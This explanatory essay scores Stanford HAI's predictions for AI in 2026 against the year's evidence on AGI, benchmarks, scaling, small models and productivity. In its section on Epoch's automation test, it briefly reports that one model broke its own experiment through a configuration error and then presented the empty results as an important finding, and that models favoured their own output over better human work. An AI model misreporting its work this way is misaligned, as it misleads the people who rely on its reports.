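# Stanford HAI's predictions for AI in 2026, checked against the year

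## What Stanford HAI predicted and how the predictions can be checked

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) studies artificial intelligence and its effects on people. On 15 December 2025 it published *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (Lynch, 2025), called "the outlook" here, in which eight Stanford faculty members described what they expected from AI in the coming year. Shana Lynch, who is HAI's head of content according to the institute's *All Work Published on Economy, Markets*, gathered their answers and wrote the introduction. The outlook covers medicine, law, economics, investment and the design of AI systems. Its main theme is that AI would now have to show how useful it is.

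Four Stanford academics founded HAI in 2019: the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, Chris Manning and James Landay, and the former provost John Etchemendy. *Stanford launches new Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Conley, 2019) reported the launch on 18 March of that year. The institute funds research, trains policymakers, runs a program for companies that want ties to it, and publishes the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on the field. In May 2026, the university merged HAI with its data science initiative, kept the HAI name and left Landay in charge. *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (Stanford HAI, 2026) put the institute's network at more than 400 scholars and its grants to date at $60 million. Landay gave the speed of AI as a reason for the merger, saying in *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (Stanford HAI, 2026)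 that the founders had not known in 2019 "how fast AI would transform life".

### The thesis and its reception

Lynch begins the introduction cautiously, writing that 2026 "may mark the moment artificial intelligence confronts its actual utility". Lynch then makes a bolder claim, that the faculty agree an era of AI evangelism is giving way to an era of AI evaluation. This means a shift from promoting AI for what it might do to measuring what it does in the places where people use it. People used to ask whether AI could do a task at all, and Lynch's new question is "How well, at what cost, and for whom?"

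The parts of that question can have different answers. Suppose a hospital spends $100,000 on a program that drafts doctors' notes, and the program saves $130,000 worth of staff time. The return on investment (ROI) is the gain minus the cost, divided by the cost, or 30% in this case. If doctors then spend another $50,000 worth of time correcting the drafts, the total cost is $150,000 and the ROI falls to about minus 13%, even if the drafts look impressive. And a good return for the hospital may not benefit its patients. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, helps measure how well a program works, but not what it costs or who benefits.

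Part of the introduction is also about what ought to happen. Lynch wrote that the coming year "demands rigor over hype", which could be true even if that rigor never appeared.

The press soon presented the article as a verdict on hype. Stanford Report (2025), the university's news service, ran it under its original title on the day it came out. A day later, the business magazine Inc. used a much stronger headline, *Stanford AI Experts Say the Hype Ends in 2026* (2025). Forbes followed on 23 December with "AI Reality Check Imminent", which Stanford HAI added to its list of coverage. HAI used similar language in January 2026 about the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. In *What Davos Said About AI This Year* (2026), Landay reported that more people there were saying "We need AI to deliver actual returns now." So six weeks after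 the outlook, one of its contributors was describing the shift it had forecast. This is thin evidence, because it is one forecaster's impression of talk at a conference, and Landay added that the hype was still there.

Nobody in the outlook predicts that hype will end. The word appears in Lynch's introduction and in the heading above one contribution, but none of the eight contributors uses it in their own text. *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026) uses it for the sensational stories that often accompany a new technology while people are unsure what it can do. Hype in that sense is what people say about AI, and it can grow or shrink in a year whether the technology improves fast or stands still.

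### Eight separate opinions

| Contributor | Field | Main expectation for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| James Landay | Computer science | No artificial general intelligence; countries seek more control over the AI they use |
| Russ Altman | Bioengineering and medicine | Scientists look harder inside AI models for the reasons behind a prediction |
| Julian Nyarko | Law | Law firms and courts ask for proof of accuracy and returns; AI takes on harder legal work |
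| Angèle Christin | Communication | More realism about AI, and a bubble that might not grow much bigger |
| Curtis Langlotz | Radiology | A "ChatGPT moment" for medicine, soon |
| Erik Brynjolfsson | Economics | Frequently updated dashboards replace arguments about AI's economic effects |
| Nigam Shah | Biomedical data science | AI developers go around slow-moving hospitals and offer free apps to users |
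| Diyi Yang | Computer science | A wish for AI that serves people's long-term development and well-being |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. Langlotz's "ChatGPT moment" refers to the surprise many people felt when they first tried a chatbot. He expects the medical equivalent to come from new foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Russ Altman is not Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

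Lynch's word "converge" overstates how much the predictions agree. Those from Nyarko, Christin and Brynjolfsson fit the thesis well. So do Landay's prediction that more companies will admit that AI has not yet raised their productivity and Russ Altman's that hospitals will get better ways to judge the products startups offer them. But Langlotz predicts a leap in what medical AI can do, which is closer to the old enthusiasm than to an audit. Shah expects evaluation to fall behind because he thinks researchers' ability to keep up through good benchmarking "will be stretched thin". Yang describes what she would like to see rather than what she expects.

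The eight contributors wrote separately. None of them gave a probability or endorsed the others' predictions, and the outlook reports no vote or survey. Later retellings nevertheless presented individual views as shared ones. *The Future of AI*, from the French AI school aivancity, says "Stanford experts agree" that 2026 will not be the year of general AI, but Landay is the only one of the eight who mentions AGI. It also credits Langlotz with a forecast that new models would cut the time needed to diagnose some rare diseases by 20 to 40%, although Langlotz gave no figure. *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026*, from the University of Economics – Varna in Bulgaria, says "Stanford faculty expect" institutions to stop asking whether AI works. Lynch's introduction invites that reading, but Nyarko, the contributor who came closest to it, wrote only about law firms and courts and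 said they "might".

### Which claims can be checked

Some of the predictions can be checked by seeing whether an event happens. "There will be no AGI" is one of them, once people agree on a definition. Others are Brynjolfsson's prediction of monthly indicators and Shah's expectation that developers will take free applications straight to users. Landay also expected at least previews of new ways to use AI beyond the chatbot. That prediction is easy to check, and easy to meet because a single preview would be enough.

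Much more of the outlook consists of trends without a threshold. Landay wrote that AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it depends on, would "gain huge steam", and that we would hear about "a lot of failed AI projects". Altman expected "more focus" on the insides of neural networks, and Christin "more realism". These claims give a direction but no amount, and nearly everything increases in a growing industry. Suppose companies start 200 AI projects one year and 100 fail, and the next year they start 400 and 150 fail. The number of failures has risen, but the failure rate has dropped from 50% to 37.5%. Whether that supports Landay's prediction depends on which number is used, and the outlook doesn't specify one.

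Some of the predictions are hard to check because they are hedged. Altman wrote that "we may get clarity" on whether biomedical AI should train one model on every type of data at once (early fusion) or train separate models and join them afterwards (late fusion). Because he wrote "may", he would not be exactly wrong even if no clarity arrived. Nyarko's "might" and Christin's remark that the bubble "might not be getting much bigger" have the same weakness. Probabilities would have solved this, because when a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, readers can count whether about seventy of them happen. Langlotz's "soon" is vague about timing. He did not name a year, but it seems fair to hold him to 2026 because the article is about 2026.

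Yang "would like to see more work" on AI that connects to how people think and collaborate. This is a wish, so no event in 2026 could show it to be false. We can still check whether developers moved in the direction she hoped for, but if they did not, that reflects on them rather than on her foresight.

A fair check starts from the exact words, hedge included. Next comes a decision on what would count for the claim and what would count against it. This has to come before the evidence, or a phrase like "huge steam" will stretch to fit whatever happened. Then comes the evidence itself, up to early December 2026, with a comparison to 2025 wherever the claim is about change. The result is one of four verdicts:

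- Borne out: it happened in 2026 much as the contributor described.
- Partly borne out: some of it happened, or it happened on a clearly smaller scale.
- Not borne out: there is enough evidence to tell, and the evidence goes against the claim.
- Undecidable: the prediction is too vague, or the evidence too thin, to settle it.

The verdict on a hedged prediction depends on whether what it describes happened, but a correct "may" earns less credit than a correct "will". A correct prediction that something already under way in December 2025 would continue also earns less credit.

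Brynjolfsson, for example, predicted that 2026 would see the emergence of "AI economic dashboards" that track where AI raises productivity, displaces workers or creates new roles. A public tool of this kind that researchers update often would count in favor of the prediction, and a year in which the evidence still came only from occasional papers would count against it. On 21 October 2026, Adam Hadhazy, writing for Stanford HAI, described dashboards from its Digital Economy Lab that measure how AI adoption is changing employment and job growth. The narrow claim that such dashboards would appear is borne out.

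That is limited support for the prediction, because Brynjolfsson directs the lab and was partly announcing his own plans. He also predicted much more than the existence of a tool, including that executives would look at measures of AI exposure every day alongside their revenue figures. (AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up.) The existence of a dashboard is not evidence that any executive opens it, so that part of the prediction needs separate evidence and a separate verdict.

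### The same pressure, a year earlier

Another problem with the outlook's thesis is that HAI had published a similar one before. Stanford HAI's *Predictions for AI in 2025* (2024), also under Lynch's name, came out on 23 December 2024 with the words "AI Skepticism" in its subtitle. Shah predicted that developers "will be under pressure to define and verify their presumed benefits" because of the money going into the technology. He also expected hospitals and researchers to examine clinical benefits more closely, and shared, transparent benchmarking to become mainstream. Dorottya Demszky, who studies education, foresaw more skepticism about AI in schools and more interest in evidence of what helps students learn.

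If pressure to prove AI's worth was the forecast for 2025, it is hard to see why 2026 should be the turning point. Perhaps the pressure grows a little every year and seems new each December. Landay's comments to CNN at the end of 2025 point that way. *How AI shook the world in 2025 and what comes next*, by Eadicicco, Gold and Duffy, quoted him as saying that AI had been "a shiny new object" in earlier years and that people had put it to much more serious uses in 2025. By his account, the change had begun before 2026.

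Another possibility is that the first forecast was early, and that people demanded proof in 2025 but got little of it. Shah's two contributions give this some support. In December 2024 he expected good benchmarking to become normal, but a year later he expected researchers to struggle to keep up with it, which suggests that shared benchmarking did not become routine in 2025.

The two articles differ in emphasis. The 2024 article led with teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and work with one another, and put the demand for evidence second. Landay also said that year that large models were improving more slowly. In the 2025 article, Lynch moved evaluation into the opening lines, but a change in what an editor puts first is weak evidence of a change in the world. Supporting the claim about 2026 would require evidence that companies, hospitals and courts tested AI more than in 2025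 or acted differently on the results, since some of them were already testing it.

### Other forecasts for 2026

Sober forecasts were common that winter. In *Predictions 2026*, Forrester wrote that AI would trade "its tiara for a hard hat" and that companies would put off 25% of their planned AI spending until 2027. It based this on its own data, in which only 15% of corporate AI decision-makers reported that their organization's operating earnings had risen over the previous twelve months, and fewer than a third could connect the value of AI to changes in profit and loss. Forrester sells advice on this problem, so some caution is warranted. Its forecast gives a specific figure, though, so a survey of planned and actual budgets could prove it wrong, and no prediction in Stanford HAI's outlook is as easy to disprove.

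The University of California, Berkeley, also collected expectations from its faculty. In that collection, Jason Pohl quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose view of the investment boom was more pessimistic than anything from Stanford. Russell expected severe economic damage if the bubble burst. He thought developers could prevent that only with breakthroughs that took them close to AGI, and that they had no cogent proposal for controlling such systems.

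Stanford HAI's outlook contrasted with the rapid progress that leaders of AI companies expected. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'*, reported in March 2025 that Sam Altman saw AGI "coming into view", while many researchers regarded such statements as marketing. Altman's remark was not a forecast for 2026 in particular.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including Benjamin Todd's own, and finds that most were too slow. Todd had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting world events, had expected the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic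 to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. The company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

Todd's scores depend heavily on benchmarks and revenue, which are easy to count and happened to rise fast. Most of the cautious forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on total output or employment by now, and Todd found none. The results in mathematics therefore don't refute the outlook. Most of the eight were writing about AI's buyers, who can still be working out what it is worth to them even as it improves much faster than forecast. Landay was the exception in that he also predicted how far general-purpose models would get, and the two camps cannot both be right about that.

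## No artificial general intelligence, and slower progress in models

In the outlook, James Landay said his biggest prediction was that there would be no AGI in 2026. He also predicted that the year would bring "asymptoting", his word for progress in AI models that levels off as it nears a limit. He explained in Lynch's article that developers were running out of training data, that much of the data was poor, and that some smaller models had already beaten huge ones. He expected more work on small, carefully chosen datasets and on models that do well with them.

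Models could improve quickly all year and still fall short of AGI, which is close to what happened in 2026. The prediction of no AGI can therefore be right even if the prediction of slower progress is wrong.

### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A program that helps a lawyer draft contracts faster does not qualify, because the lawyer still does part of the job. The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks or wages, so two people could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

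*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper scores AI on ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning about new problems and storing long-term memories. They come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a well-tested psychological theory of how human mental abilities fit together. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%.

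Because the ten abilities have equal weight, a high score in one cannot make up for a gap in another. A model with full marks for nine abilities and none for the tenth scores 90% and is not AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, concludes that the 2025 systems do not meet this definition because their abilities are "jagged", meaning strong on knowledge and weak on basics such as long-term memory. It also notes that the definition does not specify whether a model must act on its own or only answer well when prompted. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, describes AGI as "autonomous".

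François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for AI, took a third approach. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he treated intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. A model that has seen a million solved exams may be very good at exams without being very intelligent in this sense. AGI would be a system that learns unfamiliar tasks about as efficiently as people do.

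### Proofs and puzzles

The year's most impressive results came in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

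In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Credit for the method is disputed. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, reports two results on the gaps between primes. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that figure to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186.

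Under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, these results matter little. Mathematics is worth ten points, and GPT-5 already had all ten. Proving the Riemann hypothesis adds nothing to the score because the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult. The results also count for little under OpenAI's definition, because research mathematics is a tiny share of paid work. They provide little evidence of how efficiently AI learns, either. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, the Navier–Stokes proof took the equivalent of one agent working nonstop for a century.

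ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of Chollet's idea. It puts a player into small game-like environments without instructions, leaving the player to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored below 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's page from September lists scores of 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Greg Kamradt of the foundation said Astra had used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

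The jump to 99.9% comes partly from the setup. OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game, and changed two settings. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, says this harness preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models were tested under less favorable conditions. This makes the comparison with those models misleading, though the setup isn't obviously unfair, since people also remember what they were thinking between moves.

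In the November results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, reached 79% with the standard harness. Even with the standard harness, then, AI scores rose from almost nothing to more than 70% in eight months.

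Other games give mixed evidence on learning. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced a test built on a complex board game. The results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same newsletter that by October the best models were winning more than 90% of runs of the strategy video game Slay the Spire at its basic difficulty, while the best models six months earlier had struggled to beat it. That improvement came largely from new models rather than from one model getting better with practice.

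Developers have found ways to work around weak memory. In OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes during a long job and search earlier parts of it. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that such aids can hide a missing ability without supplying it, much as a diary helps someone with amnesia. This would not matter under OpenAI's definition as long as the work got done.

### AI on ordinary paid work

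*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October on a test of six models on Epoch AI's own work, which is a useful check on both of the first two definitions. Epoch gave the models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the output by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

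Epoch would have rejected every one of these outputs or sent it back for revision, and the points that models earned may have been the easy ones, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI could do 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the length limit for the tested models' answers too low, so 22% of runs returned nothing. Astra then presented this as an important finding about the models. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read. Models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clear, than at work that needed judgment.

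However, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI can do makes it look worse at the job as a whole than it is.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were about equal on Epoch's general index of AI ability. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they favored their own output over better work by people.

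Epoch is a small organization that does unusual work. The Remote Labor Index uses a broader sample of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept it as at least as good. When the index came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rise to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

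That is a sixfold increase, but it is still far from "most" work, and the index leaves out physical jobs. The individual projects also show why human judges are needed. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. An automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety also found that models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. AI failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may well score higher than Fable 5 did, but they would need to more than triple its rate to pass half of the projects.

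### Who says AGI has arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's launch that AGI was here, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. The newsletter also reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, described Astra as the automated research intern he had been waiting for. That is a more modest claim, since an intern normally works under supervision. On its launch page, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 40.9% on the company's own set of data science tasks, which is hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most work.

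Latent Space's writers made a more specific claim after using more than 20 billion tokens (pieces of words) in early tests. They concluded that Astra could do the whole job of an AI engineer. It trained models, labeled data, fixed failed runs and often managed 20 to 50 other agents at once. They estimated that one agent cost about $6 an hour, based on 33 tokens a second, or roughly 119,000 an hour, at a maximum price of $50 per million. Their claim about Astra's abilities is strong, but it covers only the junior end of one occupation, and they depended on OpenAI for early access.

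According to MindStudio, the ARC Prize team cautioned that a near-perfect score on its benchmark does not prove general intelligence, though the team saw a real advance in one kind of reasoning. Epoch concluded that AI could "not yet" do its staff's jobs, because people still had to find and fix the mistakes in the work.

Landay's first prediction was correct. By early December, no system met OpenAI's definition, and results on ordinary office work suggest that none met the looser standard of matching people across most intellectual work. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues is harder to apply because its published scores are from 2025, but AI's problems with judgment and learning make a score of 100% very unlikely. AI came closest to meeting Chollet's definition. Landay deserves some credit for saying "will" rather than "may", though few forecasters expected AGI within the year.

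### What leveling off would look like

The second prediction depends on how scaling works. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of several hundred training runs:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up the model, and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A and B are constants. Halving the last term takes about twelve times as much data, and halving it again takes about 140 times the original amount.

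Progress on this curve always levels off, and a shortage of data makes that happen sooner. But users care about what a model can do, and a small drop in loss can change that. Slightly better prediction at each step can make the difference between a proof that holds and one that fails in the middle. To find out whether ability has leveled off, researchers need to measure it over time, and single benchmarks are bad for this because models soon reach the top score.

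Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around the problem. It combines results from many benchmarks on one scale by estimating how able each model is and how hard each test is at the same time. A related mathematics index in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

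Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is two units higher. Models that took different tests can then be placed on the same scale, as long as the tests overlap enough. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and those two scores fix the scale for all the others.

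| Date | Model with the record | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The first two rows show a plateau, with the record rising by 0.3 points in almost a year. There has been no similar plateau since. Epoch AI found that the record had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this feature had improved by only 6 points a year.

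The record rose by about 12 points in 2025 and by about 19 in the first eleven months of 2026. A rise of 14 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro's score would have put Fable 5.2 at about 168. It scored 174, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) confirmed in *The Epoch Brief* that this was above the earlier trend. The estimates shift slightly as results come in. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, first put Astra at 166, three points below its later score. Corrections of that size are much too small to turn the year's gain into a plateau.

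Landay had made the same forecast in Stanford HAI's predictions for 2025, where he used the word "asymptoting" and noted that developers were releasing large models less often. He wondered whether they had used up too much of the data and whether synthetic (AI-generated) training data had been a disappointment. He thought AI would need "major breakthroughs in architecture" to do everything. This fairly described models like GPT-4, which had been improving slowly, but reasoning models had come out three months earlier, and the record rose by 12 points over the next year. Landay then repeated the forecast, and progress in 2026 contradicted it even more clearly.

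### Whether the measure can be trusted

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. A rise from 150 to 160 on the ECI need not be as much improvement as a rise from 160 to 170. If Lewis is right, a straight line on Epoch's chart could hide a slowdown or an acceleration in what people care about.

The objection is a good reason to doubt exact claims about the pace, such as that it doubled. Epoch AI's dating of the change has also varied. An earlier analysis estimated that the rate rose from about 8 to 15 points a year after April 2024. The objection is a weaker defense of Landay, because new models kept solving problems that older ones could not, however the numbers on the axis are spaced.

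A second concern is that the gains may be narrow. In April, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of ability and compared how well they predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, apparently because of reasoning models. On the fourth, built from a benchmark called WeirdML, progress was steady. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained for those conditions as much. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

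This leaves open a weaker version of Landay's claim, that progress is slower where answers are hard to check. Evidence from paid work gives it only limited support. AI is still much worse at freelance projects than at mathematics, but its pass rate on them rose sixfold in less than a year. Landay's prediction was about models in general, and the evidence does not support it. By April, his own institute, Stanford HAI, had described the field as "hitting breakthrough capabilities" in *Inside the AI Index*.

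### Ways around the shortage of data

Landay was on firmer ground about the shortage itself. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, in *Will we run out of data?* (2024), estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. They expected developers to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. With only one internet to train on, a twelvefold increase in good text is hard to find. (A Stanford-run panel of experts also sees scaling running short of good data, as Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reported.)

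Reinforcement learning is one way around this. A model tries a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. People have to supply the problems and a way to check answers, but not the solutions. The method works so well for code and mathematics because their answers are easier to check than the results of tasks like designing a clear chart. Reasoning models can also use more computing power on each answer, which improves results without new data.

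Synthetic data has done better than Landay suspected in 2024. Microsoft's Phi-4, released that December, has 14 billion parameters and was trained mostly on synthetic text. It scores 131 on the ECI, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 29 times as many parameters, scores 129. The difference is within the margin of error, but even a tie would be impressive. Phi-4 also supports Landay's belief in small models.

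The supply of human text probably did become a constraint, but developers found other ways to improve their models. Landay was wrong to expect that constraint alone to set the pace of the whole field.

### Smaller and cheaper models

Small models did gain ground in 2026. In April, the Chinese company Alibaba released a Qwen 3.6 model with 35 billion parameters that scores 145 on the ECI. That matches Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which held the record thirteen months earlier, and beats GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in early 2025, which scored 138. In July, Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small on the same day, and the smaller model scored 150 to the larger one's 149. DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored five points more than the heavier V4-Pro had three months earlier.

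Lower prices support the same conclusion. Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October and had added the low-cost Muse Ember by 9 November. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Ember at 36 and Wonder at 44 on its own index, and put Ember's cost per task at about a fiftieth of Wonder's. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. For many buyers, lower prices matter more than record scores. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

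The expensive models kept their lead, however. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.2 a score of 65, compared with 36 for Ember. Small models are reaching the level of large models from a year or so ago, but the large ones have improved since. Price is also an imperfect guide to size, since better chips or thinner profit margins can make a large model cheap.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not necessarily small. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, already had about a trillion parameters. Its successor Kimi K3 scored 157 on the ECI in July 2026, roughly matching the record from February or March. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by December the gap had narrowed to about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro and six for Amazon's Ergo. Mantell and Stewart reported that the gap in cybersecurity was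 six to seven months in October. These short gaps make it harder for the leading companies to keep an advantage, but they are weak evidence for small models or for curated data.

The prediction that smaller models would gain ground was partly right. Landay's explanation was that effort would shift toward small, well-chosen datasets, which can't be confirmed or ruled out. The leading companies seldom publish what they train on, and developers can also improve a small model by using a larger one to teach it.

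### AI that helps to build AI

If AI can do AI research, progress could speed up even without more human text. The evidence so far is suggestive. In a pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the evaluation group METR randomly gave participants one of two models and had them make a training script run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anthropic released those models only four months apart. But the pilot covers one narrow task, and research also involves choosing what to work on and waiting for experiments to finish. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that all this is getting harder to measure as models improve.

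Google DeepMind gave two different accounts, within weeks, of how much AI was speeding up its progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in its organization (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October report deserves more weight than the interview because it rested on measurements, though it may already have been out of date. Bogaart and colleagues were also cautious,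 calling Fable 5.2's record "just one data point" on the question.

Forecasters drew very different conclusions from the same year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, and the results in mathematics were a major reason for the change. Two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

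## Productivity gains and failed AI projects in companies

In the outlook, Landay predicted that more companies would say AI had not yet made them more productive, except in areas such as programming and call centers. He expected many AI projects to fail. Christin expected AI's effects to be moderate in many cases.

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. A factory that uses AI to make 1,100 chairs in the time it used to take to make 1,000 has raised its labor productivity by 10%. Landay predicted what companies would say about their productivity, which can differ from the measured figure. Executives may credit AI with gains from elsewhere or miss gains that it did bring. The prediction holds up fully only if gains outside those few areas were hard to find in 2026 and more companies said so.

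### The Federal Reserve staff paper

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four economists at the US Federal Reserve Board (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on how many people and companies use AI and how it affects investment, prices, jobs and productivity across the economy. The preliminary staff paper came out on 12 November, and its conclusions are not the Board's.

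Carollo and colleagues found that consumers and companies were adopting AI rapidly, but that most companies used it lightly or not at all. The clearest effects were on the supply side. Companies that build AI models already accounted for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, and demand from data centers had raised the price of memory chips. The higher prices of memory chips and software together raised overall inflation. The effect on national productivity appeared to be small.

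American productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Carollo and colleagues think most of the faster growth has causes other than generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images), because the rise began before the technology was in wide use.

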